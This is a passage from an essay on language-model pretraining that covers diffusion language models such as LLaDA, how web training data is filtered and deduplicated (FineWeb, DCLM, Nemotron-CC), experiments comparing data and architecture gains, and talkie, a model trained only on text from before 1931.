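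A model like BERT has two difficulties here. It was trained on texts with about 15 percent of the tokens hidden, so a reply that consists entirely of gaps is unlike anything in its training. It also predicts the word for each gap independently. Suppose the text is "She flew to (gap) (gap)", and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The model gives "New" and "Los" 50 percent each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" 50 percent each in the second. If it fills both at once, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". A next-token model avoids this because the text already includes the first word when it predicts the second.

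Multi-token prediction is meant to keep these advantages while training the model to look further ahead. Extra output layers predict the second, third or fourth token ahead from the same position. This rewards the network for computing information that is useful for later tokens. When the model generates text, the extra predictions can also serve as a draft that the main output layer checks in a single pass. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with one such extra prediction. Because the model still learns to predict the next token, the method can't show that a model could do without that objective.

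### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models turn masked prediction into a complete method of writing. The best-known example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter transformer from Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. Each step of its training works as follows:

1. The program draws a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token of a text with probability t.
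3. The network, whose attention runs in both directions, predicts all the hidden tokens at once.
4. The program adds up the losses on the hidden tokens and divides by t.

In symbols, the loss for one text is

L = −(1/t) Σ log P(xᵢ | the visible tokens), summed over the hidden positions i

Dividing by t gives each amount of masking the same total weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, t = 0.1 hides about 100, and multiplying their loss by 10 gives them the same total weight as hiding all 1,000. The average of L over all values of t is never lower than −log P(text), so a low average guarantees that the model gives real text a high probability. This guarantee does not hold for BERT's fixed masking rate.

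LLaDA starts a reply as a row of blanks and fills them all in at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the rest and predicts those again. Once it has kept "New", for example, it can use that to predict "York". Using fewer rounds is faster but makes it more likely that the words won't fit together.

| | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Diffusion | Next token | Next token |
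| Training tokens | 2.3 trillion | 15 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 65.4 | 45.9 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 49.8 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.9 | 53.1 | 46.3 |

The three models were trained on different data, so the table is only weak evidence about the effect of the training objective. It does show that a model can reach this level without being trained specifically to predict the next token. After fine-tuning on 4.5 million examples, with no reinforcement learning, LLaDA could also follow instructions over several turns of conversation.

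Nie, Zhu and colleagues conclude that a language model's abilities come from fitting the probabilities of whole texts, and that predicting tokens from left to right is only one way to do this. They add that because next-token models work in a fixed direction, they often learn a statement in that direction only, which makes it hard for them to recall the line before a given line of a poem. LLaDA beat GPT-4o at this task, although GPT-4o is much more capable overall.

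Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled the method to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a new 8-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens, over five times as many as LLaDA, and gained 21.6 points on BBH and 14.9 on ARC-Challenge.

### What diffusion costs

An earlier study found that diffusion models needed 16 times as much compute as next-token models to reach the same loss. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked this figure by training about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, using up to 10²⁰ operations each.

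The usual scoring method gave a multiple of 17.8, but it averages over random orders of filling in a text, which diffusion models don't use in practice. Scoring the same models in the order they do use, most confident token first, lowered the multiple to 12.8.

Most large diffusion models also now write in blocks. They finish one short block before starting the next, and use diffusion only within a block. This lowered the multiple further, as did giving the network one group of layers for the finished text and another for the gaps:

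| Tokens in each block | One network for everything | Separate groups of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 12.8 | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Wang, He and colleagues present this as good news for diffusion, and it is for developers who want its speed. Open diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as comparable next-token models, and companies report up to 10 times. But the table can also be read as support for next-token prediction. With blocks of one token, the model would only predict the next token, and diffusion's disadvantage shrinks steadily as the blocks approach that size. The team takes the benefit of blocks as evidence that some left-to-right order helps a model learn language.

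A likely reason diffusion takes more compute is that the model has to learn many more prediction problems. In a four-token text, a next-token model learns to predict the last token from the three before it. A diffusion model has to predict that token from all, some or none of the other three, which makes eight different problems, and each token added to the text doubles that number. Many of these problems never come up when the model writes.

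The next-token models also did best on an average of eight standard tests, and the gap in loss persisted at three times the largest budget in the main experiment. That larger budget was only about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. But LLaDA's developers found that it performed about as well as their own next-token models trained on the same data, at up to 10²³ operations. The two results are hard to reconcile. The gap might shrink at larger scales, but the larger models in the LLaDA comparison weren't quite the same size, and its developers fitted no curves. I would give more weight to the study of 1,700 models at small scales, but neither study settles the question at the largest scales.

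### When text is scarce

So far, compute has been the limit on training. If developers run out of new text before they run out of compute, they will have to train on the same text repeatedly. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that next-token models did better at first but then stopped improving and began to memorise, while diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them. An obvious explanation is that each pass hides different words, so a diffusion model never trains on quite the same task twice.

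*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of diffusion models' advantage on repeated data to the random removal of tokens from the input. Next-token models matched or beat diffusion models on such data when trained with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of discouraging memorisation. The advantage in the original comparison therefore seems to have come mostly from something engineers can add to either kind of model, rather than from the training objective.

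### How much of pretraining needs real language?

Researchers can also keep next-token prediction and replace the text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tested short warm-ups on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining. The best sequences were strings of brackets such as "( [ ) ]", in which every bracket has a partner but the pairs can overlap. A warm-up of 500 steps on these lowered the later loss on web text more than a warm-up on web text did. Much longer warm-ups did harm, and a warm-up on random strings left the model worse than no warm-up.

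*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used other patterns, generated by grids of cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell from its neighbours. Training first on 164 million tokens of these patterns improved later language modelling by up to 6 percent, a larger improvement than 1.6 billion tokens of good natural text gave.

These early experiments were mostly small, so the effect might have disappeared with more training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary data. The effect persisted but was modest. In the main tests, at 3 billion parameters, a warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.3 points, from 49.4. In a longer run, a model with the warm-up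 scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without it had reached only 62.0 after 84 billion. The warm-up used about 1 percent of the compute and saved at least 21 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found no reliable improvement from brackets on a test of grammar, although brackets nest somewhat like clauses and the earlier work had credited them with teaching grammar. The ability to find and repeat something from earlier in the text improved more consistently. Cellular automata, which have no nested structure, helped about as much as brackets. A task that only required deleting repeated symbols lowered the average by 7.2 points, perhaps because the network never had to locate a particular earlier position.

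*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested small models in several languages and found that the warm-up doesn't always help. The benefit also nearly vanished when Yamaguchi and colleagues followed the warm-up with only code and mathematics. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that different artificial tasks improve different algorithmic skills and that the benefits last through fine-tuning.

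These results suggest that a small part of what a model learns in pretraining, roughly how to look things up in a context, doesn't depend on language, but the rest apparently does. The models in these comparisons still trained on billions of tokens of ordinary data after the warm-up, and no amount of training on brackets alone could teach them what a word like "shop" means.

### The same idea applied to video

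Video contains far more detail about the physical world than text, but Levine (2025) observes in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* that training models to predict video has not produced comparable results. This suggests that prediction by itself doesn't lead to understanding. Levine's explanation is that language models learn from what people wrote after learning about the world, and so copy some of the products of human thought without having to discover how people arrived at them.

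Whoever wrote the sentence about Lena's early arrival had already picked out the relevant facts and done the subtraction, so a model that predicts "eight" can imitate that person's reasoning. A video of the same morning would show someone standing by a door. A network predicting its frames would have to get the light, the traffic and the movement of Lena's coat right, and almost none of its loss would depend on when the shop opened.

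Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that video seems the weaker source only because researchers had under-used it, and that it contains physical information that is hard to put into words. Willison quotes a later paper on Google's Veo 3 that describes early forms of visual reasoning, such as solving mazes frame by frame, and a large improvement over Veo 2.

The video models of 2026 are still unreliable at this. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave them a realistic picture and an instruction, such as to untie a knot or find a way through a maze, and scored each video on its progress and on whether it followed the rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, while Sora 2 scored 36.7 and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. Objects changed or vanished, and models broke the rules of puzzles. As a model refined a video, it mostly sharpened its first guess and seldom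 corrected a mistake. The scores are low partly because the benchmark kept only tasks that at least one model had solved and at least one had failed in a trial.

*ViGoR-Bench* (2026) shows that good-looking videos can be misleading about whether a model gets the right result. Kling 1.6, an older model, scored 77.0 percent for visual quality but reached the right result only 1.6 percent of the time.

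This fits Levine's observation, but it isn't a clean test of the explanation. Many of these models use diffusion to refine a whole clip rather than predicting one frame after another. They also take written instructions, so they have learned from language as well as video. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) points out that developers have optimised many of them for creative work, not reasoning. A video model with the data, compute and years of tuning that language models have had might do much better. If Levine is right, however, the text matters more than the prediction objective, so changing the text should change a language model a great deal even when the objective stays the same.

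## How much of the improvement comes from better training data?

In small models, better training data has saved more compute than better architectures and training methods. In an experiment from September 2026, switching from a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, while updating the architecture and training methods over the same period improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Part of the gain from data comes from choosing text that resembles the tests, and the gain probably shrinks as models get bigger.

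### From web page to training text

For GPT-3, OpenAI kept only about 1 percent of the web crawl it started with. Developers now select text in more steps, and most companies keep the details secret. The company Hugging Face, however, published the details for its open dataset, FineWeb. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and tested their choices by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the text.

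Suppose the crawl has picked up a blog post about why tea turns bitter when the water is too hot. The post goes through five steps:

1. A program extracts the text from the page's code, which also contains menus, adverts and a cookie notice. Common Crawl supplies its own plain-text version, but this keeps too much of the menus, so the team used a stricter extractor.
2. Basic filters check that the site isn't on a list of adult sites, that the text is probably English, and that it doesn't repeat itself too much.
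3. Deduplication finds near-copies. If two other sites have copied the post, the program keeps one of the three at random.
4. Further rules look at the shape of the text. For example, they remove a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The post passes because it consists of full sentences, but a recipe that is mostly a list of ingredients might not.
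5. A classifier scores the page from 0 to 5 for educational value. Pages that score at least 3 go into a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu. A post that explains the chemistry of tea might get a 3, while a shop's page for a teapot would probably get less.

| After this step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction and basic filters | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | 15 trillion |
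| Classifier | 1.3 trillion |

Deduplication can't compare every page with every other page, because there are billions of them. Instead, FineWeb uses a method named MinHash. The program lists all the five-word phrases on a page, gives each phrase a number that looks random but is always the same for that phrase, and keeps the smallest. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity s, which is the share of all their phrases that appear on both. The program does this with 112 different numberings, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group match. The probability of this is

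1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This gives 5 percent for pages with a similarity of 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and over 99.9 percent at 0.9.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always help. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all 96 snapshots together, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them did little better than one trained on text with all its duplicates. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots, while much of the text that appears only once is junk. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes repeating some documents in the training set depending on how many copies the crawl contained.

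For the classifier, the team had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages, with a focus on school-level knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings and ran it over all 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb scored 33 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 46 percent on the science questions in ARC. A model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on ARC.

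### The case for data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute doesn't explain. In August 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba that has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge thinks matching Qwen3's performance using data like Llama 2's would take orders of magnitude more compute.

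Millidge defines better data as data that is closer to the tasks people want models to do or, more cynically, to the tests. Qwen3's training data prepared it for these tests from the start, while Llama 2's did not. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts and the history of spam, but the tests don't cover those subjects. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and mid-training were important new methods, though both depend on having the right data.

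Millidge presents this as a conclusion from experience, without detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example can't show how much the better data helped, because Qwen3 also trained on more text than Llama 2, which means more compute for a model of a given size. Millidge therefore proposed training a 2022 model recipe and a 2025 one on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more.

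Two years earlier, James Betker's *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (2023) had made the stronger claim that the dataset alone determines a model's behavior, and that everything else is a way of efficiently applying compute to it. Betker had trained many generative models at OpenAI and noticed that, with enough parameters and training time, nearly all models trained on the same dataset ended up behaving the same way. Very different image generators, for instance, produced the same images.

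This claim is about where models end up after enough training, so it is compatible with large differences in how much compute they need to get there. But real training runs stop well before that point. For example, among the models that Allen-Zhu trained on the same web text, the linear ones were far worse than the transformers at finding a fact stated earlier in the prompt. So at the amounts of compute people can afford, the architecture still affects what a model can do.

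### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han published an experiment like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and included changes to the optimiser, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, whose developers used a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

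Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, all with the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. At each budget, they tried different model sizes and used the loss on held-out text to find the best balance between size and training tokens. To compare the datasets, they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss for this comparison because some text is easier to predict.

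Each gain is the compute used with the older recipe or dataset divided by the smallest amount of compute with which the newer one reached the same score. A gain of 12.0 at 10¹⁹ operations means that the newer dataset needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations. Each point on the underlying curves is based on at least three runs with different random seeds.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Average gain per year |
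|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

(The total for both follows from the yearly rate.)

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, with one seed each. A simple model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. The other 12 percent could be noise or come from recipes that suit particular datasets, and a single run of each combination can't distinguish between these explanations.

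Measured in compute, however, the two gains overlap substantially. If the gains of 12.0 from data and 3.7 from the recipe were independent, they would multiply to about 44, but the team measured 15. This implies that the 2025 recipe would add a factor of only about 1.25 for someone who already had the 2025 dataset, while the dataset would add about 4 for someone who already had the recipe. Data contributes more in either order, but its lead is less precise than the separate figures suggest. One possible reason for the overlap is that the newest combination needs so little compute to match the 2019 baseline that the models involved are tiny, and newer recipes may help less at that size.

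In two comparisons, the newer option did worse. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ operations, although it had done better at smaller budgets and reached a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmarks. The Pile also did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, code, patents and legal opinions, which may help little with easy questions in everyday English. The team expects it to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains far more text. They had to extrapolate the multipliers for both NeoX and the Pile.

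The result for the Pile shows how much a dataset's value depends on the test, and a coding test could rank the datasets very differently. Patel and Han also point out that they tuned little besides the learning rate, so the gains from model recipes are more uncertain than their error bars suggest. Their largest compute budget was only about one thirty-thousandth of what was used for GPT-3. That is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters, using the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

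They think model research mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, rather than because it made small ones cheaper. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and attention over long texts can become too slow. Better normalisation, mixture-of-experts layers and faster ways of computing attention address these problems, but they bring little benefit to a model that wouldn't have had them.

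### Larger models with different data

Several groups have compared datasets at larger scales while keeping the model recipe fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, assembled 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text from Common Crawl and trained standard transformers on different selections from it. Their main score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Scores in different rows of this table aren't comparable:

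| Choice | Model size | Weaker option | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 1.4 billion | Common Crawl's own text: 20.7 | Strict extractor: 24.5 |
| Filtering | 1.4 billion | Rules only: 27.5 | Rules and classifier: 30.2 |
| Examples of good text for the classifier | 6.9 billion | Wikipedia: 35.7 | Answers and explanations: 41.0 |
| Share of pages to keep | 6.9 billion | Top 20 percent: 38.7 | Top 10 percent: 41.0 |

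The best classifier was simple. It used only words and pairs of words, and was trained to distinguish about 200,000 good documents from random web pages. Using Wikipedia as the good documents worked much worse than using a mixture of answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Human judgements of quality also did little to identify text that improved the models.

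The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, helped a 7-billion-parameter model reach 64 percent on MMLU after 2.6 trillion tokens of training. Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent but took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

At NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, compared finished datasets by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each:

| Dataset | Unique tokens of web text | Average of ten tasks | MMLU |
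|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 0.6 trillion | 60.1 | 59.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.4 trillion | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | 53.2 | 42.9 |

These are large differences for models with the same architecture and compute. The datasets supplied only 73 percent of the training tokens, and the rest was the same mix of code, books, papers and other sources in every run. The gaps might have been larger if the datasets had supplied all the tokens. But filtering doesn't explain all of NVIDIA's lead, because nearly half of Nemotron-CC-HQ consists of questions and answers that a language model wrote from web pages, and several of the ten tests have a similar format.

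The classifiers probably don't explain the gap between DCLM and FineWeb-Edu either. When Su and colleagues at NVIDIA applied both to the same crawl snapshots, the FineWeb-Edu classifier did slightly better, scoring 59.0 against 58.4. The two overlapped on only a tenth of the pages that at least one of them rated highly. Combining several classifiers let the team keep 25 percent of the text instead of about 10, and the score rose slightly to 59.4. Any single filter seems to throw away a lot of useful web text.

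Careful tuning can raise scores almost as much as a better dataset. Allen-Zhu trained an 8-billion-parameter transformer on the same NVIDIA data with the same budget, and it scored 2.5 points higher than NVIDIA's own model. That is close to the 3.1-point gap between Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM. Each dataset study used the same recipe for all the datasets it compared, so tuning doesn't undermine its rankings, but differences in tuning make comparisons between models from different groups unreliable.

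### A scaling law with data quality

Scaling laws usually count tokens without regard to their quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a term for it:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss. Q is the quality of the data, which is above 0 and at most 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. To vary Q, the researchers took web text from C4 and replaced half the tokens in some documents with random ones. If they damaged a quarter of the documents, they set Q to 0.75. They trained 63 small language models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens, with up to half the documents damaged.

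The fitted values of β and γ were both about 0.4. Because D^0.4 × Q^0.4 equals (D × Q)^0.4, halving the quality raises the loss about as much as halving the number of tokens. With a billion tokens, damaging half of the documents raises the loss by about 0.12, and doubling the amount of text would offset this increase. The damaged documents therefore contributed almost nothing, but they did little harm beyond replacing undamaged text.

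Subramanyam and colleagues describe the effect of damage as less than proportional because γ is below 1, but the amount of useful data depends on γ divided by β, which is close to 1 here. In their translation experiments, the ratio was about 0.7, so those damaged examples were still of some use.

The formula is a neat summary, but real web pages are seldom bad in this way. An advert can be in good English, and whether it counts as low quality depends on what the model is for. The formula also assumes that quality matters equally to small and large models, but the language models were all the same size.

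### Do filters teach the test?

Developers usually choose a filter by training models on the filtered text and checking their benchmark scores. This could favor text that improves those scores but doesn't help with anything else. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, tests this by deliberately selecting text to match benchmarks. The researchers ranked web pages by how closely they resembled example questions from a set of benchmarks, kept the top 10 percent, and trained over 500 models.

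Selecting for ten common benchmarks reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on them by a factor of 4.7 compared with no selection, and by 1.8 to 2.8 compared with the best existing filters. The researchers also selected pages for 39 other benchmarks. These are the scores of models with 7 billion parameters after 1.4 trillion tokens:

| How the pages were chosen | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
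|---|---|---|
| Similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Each selection did best on the benchmarks it was meant for, so the gains from filtering are partly specific to the tests it targets. But about half of the benefit carried over to tests that weren't used in the selection. Without selection, the score on the ten common benchmarks was 63.3. Selecting for those ten added 3.2 points, and selecting for the 39 others added 1.7. DCLM's good result on the 39 is weaker evidence that gains carry over, because those benchmarks come from the set of tests that DCLM's developers used.

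Choosing training pages to resemble one test helped much less on other tests. In a smaller set of runs, pages chosen to resemble HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, gave the best HellaSwag score but only 29 percent on MMLU, barely above guessing.

Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the improvement. Selecting pages with the benchmarks' training questions worked as well as using the test questions, and removing pages that overlapped with the tests lowered the average score by only 0.2 points. Li and colleagues had also deleted the MMLU questions and answer options they found in DCLM-Baseline, and the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7.

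Training data that raises benchmark scores can still make a model worse at other tasks. FineWeb-Edu has more text on education and history than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it are better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), also from Apple, reports that filtering with a classifier improves task scores without necessarily making a model better at predicting the high-quality text the classifier was trained to recognise. "Quality" in this research mostly means usefulness for the chosen tests, much as Millidge suggests. Some of the 12.0-fold gain in Patel and Han's experiment probably reflects this, because the newer filters were developed with similar tests in mind.

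### Do large models need filtering?

A small model has few parameters to spare for spam and cookie notices, but a large one might learn them without losing anything useful. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered web crawl with five filtered versions of the same text. They trained models of several sizes until the loss stopped improving or they reached their compute limit, and measured the average loss on three cleaner datasets.

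Filtering was clearly better for a model with 15 million parameters, but models with at least 330 million eventually reached a lower loss with the unfiltered text than with any filter. When Mohri and colleagues added other web pages with their words in random order, the 330-million-parameter model even improved after enough training, unless the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original text. A scrambled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

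This result is mostly about what to do when text runs out. DCLM's filter kept only about 2 percent of the text, or 14 million tokens. A model trained for 10 billion tokens has to repeat the filtered text about 700 times, but the unfiltered text only 15 times. Filtered text can still be better per token when there is enough of it.

The larger the supply of text, the longer a model has to train before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A model with a billion parameters reached that point after about one pass through 670 million tokens of crawled text, but needed ten passes when the supply was 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to the full 240 trillion tokens and predict that unfiltered text will beat moderately filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. The full supply is 24,000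 times as large as any they tested, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

The best filter probably becomes looser well before that point. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, keeping the top 3 percent of the text works best at 10²⁰ training operations, but keeping the top 30 percent works best at 10²³. Developers of large models also need more text than a strict filter leaves. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from the full Nemotron-CC dataset. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens.

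The choice of data still mattered a great deal in NVIDIA's shorter runs, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the largest run in Patel and Han's experiment. Models trained on the best and worst datasets scored 7 points apart. These runs don't show whether the efficiency gain is still close to 12-fold at that scale, because NVIDIA compared the datasets at only one training budget and didn't train on data from 2019.

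## Does the training text have to come from the web?

The training text doesn't have to come from the web, although models trained on other text have so far done worse on knowledge. In April 2026 three researchers released talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. It does about as well as a matching model trained on web text on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but it does worse on tests of knowledge and can barely program.

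The web has far more text than any library. FineWeb alone holds 15 trillion tokens, almost 60 times as many as talkie's training set. The web also covers nearly every subject and style, and it includes kinds of text that hardly exist elsewhere, such as computer code, questions followed by answers, and reports of recent events. Other collections of text have only some of these advantages, which helps to show what each one contributes.

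### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a transformer with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The text ends at 1930 because works published up to then are in the public domain in the United States. Training talkie took about a fifteenth as much compute as training GPT-3, mainly because talkie is a much smaller model. GPT-3 trained on only slightly more text, 300 billion tokens.

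The team trained the web-trained twin on FineWeb, using the same architecture and compute. The twin did better on average. The two models were close on language understanding and numeracy, but the twin did better on knowledge questions. Many of these questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from badly transcribed text and from differences in the subjects the two collections cover.

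Standard tests favor the twin because they are recent and in modern English. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested both models on the past, using 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. It checked whether each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model did so.

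| Model | Missing phrases and sentences | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

Here talkie leads its twin by 10 points on knowledge, so each model seems to do better on questions about what its own training text covers. The lead on missing phrases means less, because modern models can score below chance on those questions by giving a wrong answer in modern prose a higher probability than the real one. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 on period text fixed most of this problem but did not improve its knowledge score.

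When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge and inference, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. The two differ so much in size and post-training that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training text. But GPT-6 Astra's score does show that a model trained on modern text can answer questions about the nineteenth century well.

### Programming without ever having seen a program

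Code is the clearest example of content missing from old text. Levine and colleagues trained pairs of old-text and web-text models at several sizes and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct.

The old-text models did far worse than the web-text ones, though they improved slowly with size. All of their correct answers were either single lines, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to one of the examples. For example, one prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by copying the encoding function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

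Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since any arithmetic textbook from 1900 shows subtraction undoing addition. But with 100 attempts at each problem, a model that copies an example and changes one symbol will sometimes be right by luck.

### Bad scans and leaks

Every document from before 1931 started out on paper, and most reach a training set through optical character recognition (OCR), in which a program converts a scanned page into text. The results can be very poor. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" became "everytliinff".

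To measure the damage, Levine and colleagues trained models on the same old texts in different transcriptions and averaged the results over 63 tests:

| Transcription | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| By people | 100% |
| By ordinary OCR, then cleaned with simple text-matching rules | 68% |
| By ordinary OCR | 30% |

The announcement defines learning efficiency only loosely, as a comparison of performance at the same compute. Still, the effect is large for a difference unrelated to the content of the texts. The twin learned from pages that were digital from the start, so comparing the two models probably understates how well clean old text would work. Newer OCR systems built on language models make fewer errors, but the team found that these systems sometimes insert modern facts into the old documents.

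Modern facts also get into the training text through wrong dates in library catalogues and through introductions and footnotes added later. The team filtered documents with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the current version has learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

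These leaks are probably too small to explain talkie's scores. In a separate test of 1,744 historical events, talkie's chat version said something correct about 53 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it.

Talkie's conversational ability, however, owes a good deal to a modern model. Levine and colleagues began the post-training with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, which they turned into pairs of instructions and responses. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the ones it preferred. This raised talkie's average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The team accepts that the modern models' influence makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. For example,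 the 7-billion-parameter version talked in listicles after the reinforcement learning. Talkie is therefore good evidence that a model can be pretrained without the web, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot can be built without it.

Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. Levine's team also estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. If so, there is enough text in old books and newspapers to train ChatGPT's base model, but not enough for the 15-trillion-token training runs that are common now.

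### A second model, from 1913

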